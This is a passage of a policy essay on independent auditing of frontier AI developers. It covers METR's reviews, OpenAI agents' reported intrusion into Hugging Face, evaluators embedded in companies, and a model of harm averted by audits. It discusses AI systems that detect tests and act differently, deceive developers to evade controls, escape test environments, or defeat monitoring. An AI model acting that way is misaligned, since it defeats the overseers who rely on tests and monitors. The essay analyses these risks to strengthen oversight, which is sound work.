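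Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their research too. This concern is reasonable, since rivals could use the details whether or not they cared about safety. But readers have to trust METR for much of its central estimate. METR at least disclosed that the missing evidence was important, which readers of a redacted document would not ordinarily know.

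In a separate review, METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Auditors in Gujarat rarely reported findings that the factories paying them would dislike, so METR's willingness to disagree publicly with the company that had invited it is encouraging. But a single voluntary review is weak evidence about auditors in general, because a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline to invite an auditor.

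On November 10, five days after the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It may have done so partly because of METR's findings, but the company said it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement came in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. Misleading statements in an S-1 can bring heavy liability, so securities law may have prompted the disclosure as much as METR did.

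### An inquiry that OpenAI paid for

METR's other inquiry followed an actual attack earlier in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

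The inquiry therefore depended on OpenAI for both its funding and its main tool. METR may have had good reasons for this, since reviewing everything that agents did may require a powerful model, and the company under investigation can supply one without sending its confidential records to a competitor. The credits also probably cost OpenAI less than their list price. But if related models tend to miss the same things, the investigating model could miss what the attacking model missed, and METR would have had to check the investigating model's work by other means.

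The computing credits alone were worth 16 times what Virginia budgeted for its entire study of IVOs. This matters for any plan to rely on independent auditors, because a non-profit or small state agency that had to buy this much computing for each serious incident could not afford many investigations.

The Illinois law might not require a developer to report an intrusion like this one. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to evade its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly increases catastrophic risk. The June federal draft would have counted any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident.

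### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also need people inside the company who will talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

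The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is unclear from the public record who is right. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still reveal information the company is entitled to protect, and a company can enforce a confidentiality policy more strictly against people who have embarrassed it. In either case, other employees may conclude that speaking to an outside reviewer is risky and be unsure what they are allowed to say. This could make audits less effective, since insiders often know of problems that no document records. In Dyck and colleagues' study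 of corporate fraud, employees exposed more cases than auditors did.

New legal protections may not cover employees who talk to outside evaluators or auditors. The Illinois law forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. It does not name outside evaluators, or the auditors it requires, among the protected recipients. An employee who told an auditor about a hidden test result would have to rely on other laws or on the company's goodwill.

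### Whether any audit has reduced harm

Nobody has yet measured whether an AI audit reduced harm. Wright and colleagues counted published audits, and the Comptroller examined how the city enforced its law, but neither measured whether employers treated applicants more fairly as a result. METR estimated how quickly one company's models were improving and investigated a past attack involving another company. Its work may have led either company to behave more safely, but no one has shown that it did.

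Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still hard to design, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. Auditors have no test as easy to repeat as the pollution readings in Gujarat for measuring the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

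Researchers will also have difficulty comparing audited developers with similar unaudited ones, because Illinois will require audits of all large developers at the same time. Smaller developers are exempt, but they differ in money, staff and the models they build. The law covers perhaps a dozen companies at most, whereas the trial of Gujarat's auditors included 473 factories.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, and the state will publish its first annual report on them by January 2029. The law requires the state to combine the incidents and remove the companies' names, so researchers who rely on the report will not be able to check whether developers with good audits had fewer incidents than those with bad ones.

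## What the record implies for AI auditing

Since nobody has measured whether AI audits reduce harm, any estimate of their effect has to come from the record of other kinds of oversight. A simple model shows where that record bears on the answer. An audit can avert harm by leading a developer to correct a fault before it does damage. The share of harm averted in this way is

coverage × detection rate × chance of correction in time.

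Coverage is the share of the harm that would come from the companies, models and activities that auditors examine. The detection rate is the share of dangerous faults there that the auditors find and report. The last term is the chance that someone fixes a reported fault before it causes harm.

Audits may also make developers more careful in advance. If this deterrence removes a share d of the harm, auditors can only help to correct what remains, so the total share averted is

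d + (1 − d) × coverage × detection rate × chance of correction in time.

These numbers depend most on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, whether it can detect the fault, what consequences a finding has, and how often the harm occurs.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, who failed to report most breaches of the particulate limit. False reports became much rarer under the reform. Credit ratings paid for by issuers are also biased. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which reviews other industries for lessons on auditing AI, describes similar problems. Car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones, and stations that fail too many cars lose customers. Financial auditors do worse work for clients who may later buy other services from them.

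AI auditors should face the same incentive, because a developer can also drop an auditor it dislikes. Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat could use it because many firms knew how to sample chimney emissions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI models for deception, had 15 to 20. Random assignment among a handful of organisations would stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, but each auditor would know that it would soon be assigned to the same developers again.

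Auditors depend on developers for access as well as fees. Developers decide who examines their next model, so Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. This pressure can also affect a non-profit that takes no money from a developer. Paying auditors from a public fund would therefore work better if the law also guaranteed them access.

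Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Fortune (2026) published an argument that independent verification would make frontier AI insurable, because insurers now have no trusted outside assessment to rely on. This could work for ordinary losses. But an insurer cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to care whether a catastrophe would cost ten times its capital or a hundred times.

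Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model for now because there is so little evidence on the alternatives. That is reasonable when deciding which alternative would suit AI, but too cautious about the usual arrangement, in which the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Evidence from factories, cars and bonds consistently shows that auditors are more lenient under it.

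### What the auditor can see

The best evidence on access comes from foreign audit firms, whose work seems to have improved where American inspectors could examine it, though this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which audits by the accounting firm PwC missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. They consider lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing, and note that every established audit system they surveyed gives auditors some confidential information.

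An AI auditor with too little access may test the wrong thing. For years, outside evaluators mostly tested models in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before selling it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.

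Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company. A public chatbot may be safe while a version built for one customer has fewer safeguards. Or a company may protect its public service well but keep the model itself on a poorly secured server, where thieves could copy it and then run it without any safeguards. In the model above, these are failures of coverage, which better testing of the public product would not fix.

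Auditors also have to use the access they have. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a study of what financial oversight can teach AI auditors, describes Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had assessed the company for the safety mark that European law requires. A patient argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to read business records, test the devices or visit unannounced. German courts cleared TÜV, while French courts held it liable for the same conduct. EU rules now require unannounced visits.

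The SEC made a similar mistake with Madoff when it failed to ask the securities depository about his trades. The Illinois law lets AI auditors see whatever they reasonably need, but they may still not read the records that matter. It would help to require every auditor to make a short list of checks, such as comparing a developer's records of computing use with the models it says it has trained.

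### Whether the auditor can detect the fault

Even with full access to a company's books, financial auditors publicly expose little corporate fraud: about 3 percent, if a third of frauds come to light and auditors expose a tenth of those. They will have stopped other frauds privately by insisting on corrections, so their contribution is larger, but nobody knows by how much.

How well AI auditors do may depend on how thoroughly they investigate. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and give their own rough cost estimates.

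| Level | Typical work | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of testing one system, relying heavily on what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months of work, with internal documents, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
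| 3 | Several years of continuous monitoring, with access to all models | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks designed to defeat deliberate deception | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon. So the audits they consider practical today could expose carelessness, but would probably miss a developer that set out to deceive, as Madoff did.

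An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, a difficulty that most audits do not have. Frequent testing helps little if the model detects every test. The closest precedent is Volkswagen's software, which detected emissions tests, and the remedies in that case have counterparts in AI. Auditors can monitor a model in ordinary use and study its internal workings for signs that it has detected a test. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, so investigators could look for a particular piece of code. A model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, and researchers can interpret only part of what goes on inside it.

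Auditors will also disagree about what they see. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made food inspectors more accurate and consistent. These methods should help AI auditors somewhat, but the food inspectors had a code to learn. Langenbucher notes that terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" still lack the settled meaning that accountants give to "going concern".

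### What follows from a finding

Monitors in factory chimneys in Gujarat did not reduce emissions until the readings could cost the factories money. This lesson should apply to AI better than any other, because it depends on what a company stands to lose and hardly at all on the technology. But deterring a developer that expects to gain billions by releasing a model before its rivals would take a far larger penalty than deterring a textile factory, and the maximum fine in Illinois is $3 million.

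Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable for their algorithms. The Gujarat trial is consistent with this. Reforming the audits there cut pollution without any change in the penalties, but the regulator already punished the worst polluters severely, and those were the ones that cleaned up. The trial also shows that penalties achieve little when the audits are false.

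A stronger consequence would be to keep a dangerous model off the market. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for mandatory outside audits and for governments to be able to block unsafe models as they ground unsafe aircraft. If release required approval, as it does for medicines, an official's hesitation would block dangerous models but also delay useful ones. A ban on release would not affect a model the developer was already using internally.

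Corrections also have to come quickly. American inspectors keep certain defects in an audit firm's work secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months. A frontier AI developer may have replaced the audited model by then. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes its models, its filters or the tools a model can use. If a finding stays current for four weeks, a yearly audit is up to date for about 8 percent of the year.

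One proposal is for an audit finding to lapse automatically once one of its main assumptions no longer holds. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, once or twice a year, while software would continuously monitor the models for changes in behavior. This would help with changes that auditors already know how to measure. But Krywko warns in the *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Checking more often with an outdated test would not solve that problem.

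### How often the harm occurs

Regulators learn from harms that happen often, as Gujarat's regulator did from chimney readings in Surat. When a harm has never happened, the only data are from years without it, and regulators can learn very little from those.

Suppose each developer has the same unknown chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that the years are independent. The chance of seeing none in n developer-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that would make such a quiet record only 5 percent likely:

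(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

To show that a developer's risk of causing a catastrophe is below 1 percent a year, researchers would need about 300 developer-years without one. A dozen developers would take 25 years to accumulate that record. Showing that the risk is below 0.1 percent a year would take the same dozen 250 years.

Measuring how much audits reduce risk is even harder. If audits cut a developer's annual risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a study would need roughly 4,700 developer-years with audits and as many without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

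Even these figures are optimistic, because developers copy one another's methods and may share the same hidden flaw. A dozen companies without an incident therefore provide less evidence of safety than they would if their methods were independent. The risk also changes as models improve, so ten safe years with weak models would provide little evidence about the next, more powerful one.

The same formula applies to tests of a model. If a model passes 3,000 independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand. At a million uses a day, that would mean up to 1,000 failures daily. This limit holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

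Auditors can partly make up for the rarity of catastrophes by studying near misses. AI agents break out of test environments much more often than catastrophes occur, so auditors could learn whether such escapes become rarer after a company changes its controls. Raji and colleagues recommend a national system for reporting AI incidents, and cite the confidential reports that help aviation authorities find hazards. A rise in reports could mean that companies had become more honest or that their systems had become more dangerous, and a future catastrophe might have no familiar warning signs. But near misses are the only frequent events that provide evidence about catastrophes, and the Illinois law collects few reports of them because it excludes most losses of control that injure nobody.

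### Two illustrations

This table uses invented inputs to show how the model behaves. One column describes a frequent and measurable harm, with an independent auditor and penalties for violations. The other describes a rare catastrophe, with an auditor that the developer hires and no penalty for a bad report.

| | Frequent harm | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 20% |
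| Chance of correction in time | 50% | 30% |
| Averted by correction | 28% | 3% |
| Deterrence | 10% | 0% |
| Total averted | about 35% | 3% |

The 35 percent is within the range of several effects that researchers have measured in finance, and somewhat above the fall in emissions in Surat. Random safety inspections of American workplaces prevent a much smaller share of injuries. These comparisons are only a weak check, because many other inputs would give the same total.

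Because the model multiplies its inputs, a given increase helps most when it goes to the lowest one. For the rare catastrophe, adding 20 percentage points to coverage would raise the share of harm prevented from 3 to about 4 percent. Adding them to correction would raise it to 5 percent, and adding them to detection would raise it to 6 percent. Even if auditors examined everything and developers fixed every reported fault at once, a detection rate of 20 percent would still leave 80 percent of the harm. For the frequent harm, the lowest input is the chance of correction, so stronger penalties would help more than better tests.

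These conclusions depend on which input is lowest. Officials knew a good deal about the problems in Flint and at Silicon Valley Bank and still acted too late, so the chance of correction for AI may be well below 30 percent. In that case, the power to compel action would matter more than better tests. The inputs also affect one another. Raji and colleagues suggest that access may matter only when the auditor is independent, and penalties give a developer a reason to hide its faults.

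Audits that reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 3 percent can still be worth the money. A 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, and 3 percent of that is $300 million. Auditing a dozen developers at $5 million each would cost $60 million. But the audits could also do harm by reassuring people, as the SEC's examinations of Madoff did. If clean reports led customers or governments to relax their own precautions, and this raised the risk by more than about 3 percent, the audits would make the world less safe.

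### Auditing the auditors

Raji et al. and Brundage et al. both want a body that would inspect AI auditors and discipline bad ones, as the PCAOB does for financial auditors. The foreign audit firms that improved under inspection are fairly good evidence for the idea. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that would gain from a larger market. This is a reason to check its estimates of how much auditing the world needs, but self-interest would not lead these authors to propose a body with power over auditors.

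Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give private firms a larger role. Governments would decide what outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and methods, and would lose their licences if they missed the government's targets. Hadfield and Clark argue that this would attract private investment into testing tools that governments are unlikely to build. Officials could also watch five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. (Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such a regulator would oversee.)

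The scheme suits self-driving cars better than frontier AI because a government can count car accidents. Frontier AI has about a dozen developers, so officials would have almost as many regulators to watch as companies. Hadfield and Clark accept that an industry of two or three companies could not sustain competing regulators. Their example of a catastrophic risk, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, also lacks an outcome to measure. They suggest having an expert group judge whether a testing firm's work justifies "high confidence" that a model is safe from such misuse. The government would then need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to provide.

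They warn that private checks can fail when the state relies on them without supervision, citing the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the aviation authority's underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They reply that ordinary regulation also fails without political will. That is true, but a government that lacks the will may find it easier to neglect its duties when a licensed firm appears to be performing them.

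Courts could also discipline auditors. Some scholars of financial markets favour strict liability, under which an auditor must pay for harm caused by what it approved, even if it was careful. Langenbucher thinks this would work badly for AI because standards are unsettled and auditors see only part of a system, so auditors who feared liability would demand excessive precautions. Reputation is an unreliable substitute. A new firm has no reputation to lose and may win business by being lenient. Established firms may have a conflict of interest because they sell consulting to the companies they audit.

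Langenbucher would instead accredit auditors, set rules for their independence, and make them publish their general methods along with a short certificate or score for each company. A score protects trade secrets, but it hides the reasoning that a sceptical reader would want to check, and Langenbucher expects people to read AI certificates as broader guarantees than they are. With a dozen frontier developers to cover, auditors could publish a reasoned report on each. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence that licensing improves professionals' work as mixed, and they prefer accreditation partly because it would restrict the supply of auditors less than licensing would. A middle course would be to hold auditors liable when they skip an obvious check, such as reading the implant maker's invoices, but not when they miss a fault that nobody yet knows how to find.

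### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company began giving a METR team such access in October and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that outsiders can study the evidence and report their conclusions. It says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

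OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. A voluntary pledge lets the developer decide how much access is enough.

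Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in terms that favor evaluators, but the history of inspection supports each of these conditions. Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, that evaluators try to prove or disprove them, and that the results be public. This would make it harder for developers to satisfy auditors with vague assurances, although they could still avoid making the claims they were least sure of.

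The main objection to embedding is that an evaluator with a desk at a famous AI company may come to share its outlook, a risk known as cultural capture. Many evaluators also come from the same small professional community as the developers' staff. For example, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. The research that Raji and colleagues review gives the objection some support. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient toward factories they had inspected before. Credit rating teams were also less accurate when they dealt with clients directly.

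But familiarity also brings knowledge. An outsider may need months to learn how a company trains its models and where problems could go unnoticed, and the evidence on forcing financial auditors to rotate is mixed for the same reason. Former employees of AI companies may also share the safety staff's worries more than the sales department's ambitions. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk report after working closely with the company, though this was before METR had employee-like access.

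Suppose embedding an evaluator raises the share of dangerous faults it notices from 10 to 30 percent, but friendship and deference lead it to report only half of what it notices. It would still report 15 percent of the faults, compared with 10 percent for an outsider who reports everything. Embedding would do worse only if familiarity suppressed more than two-thirds of the findings. But if an outsider could already notice 25 percent, losing a fifth of the embedded evaluator's findings would more than cancel the gain. Embedding is therefore most useful where outsiders can see least, as with models that a company uses only internally.

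Companies could keep most of the benefit and reduce the risk by having a second team, with no social ties to the developer, re-check a random sample of the embedded team's conclusions. Gujarat's re-checks did this for pollution readings. The second team would need access to the same records, and its members would have to come from the same few hundred experts, at least until more people learn to do the work.
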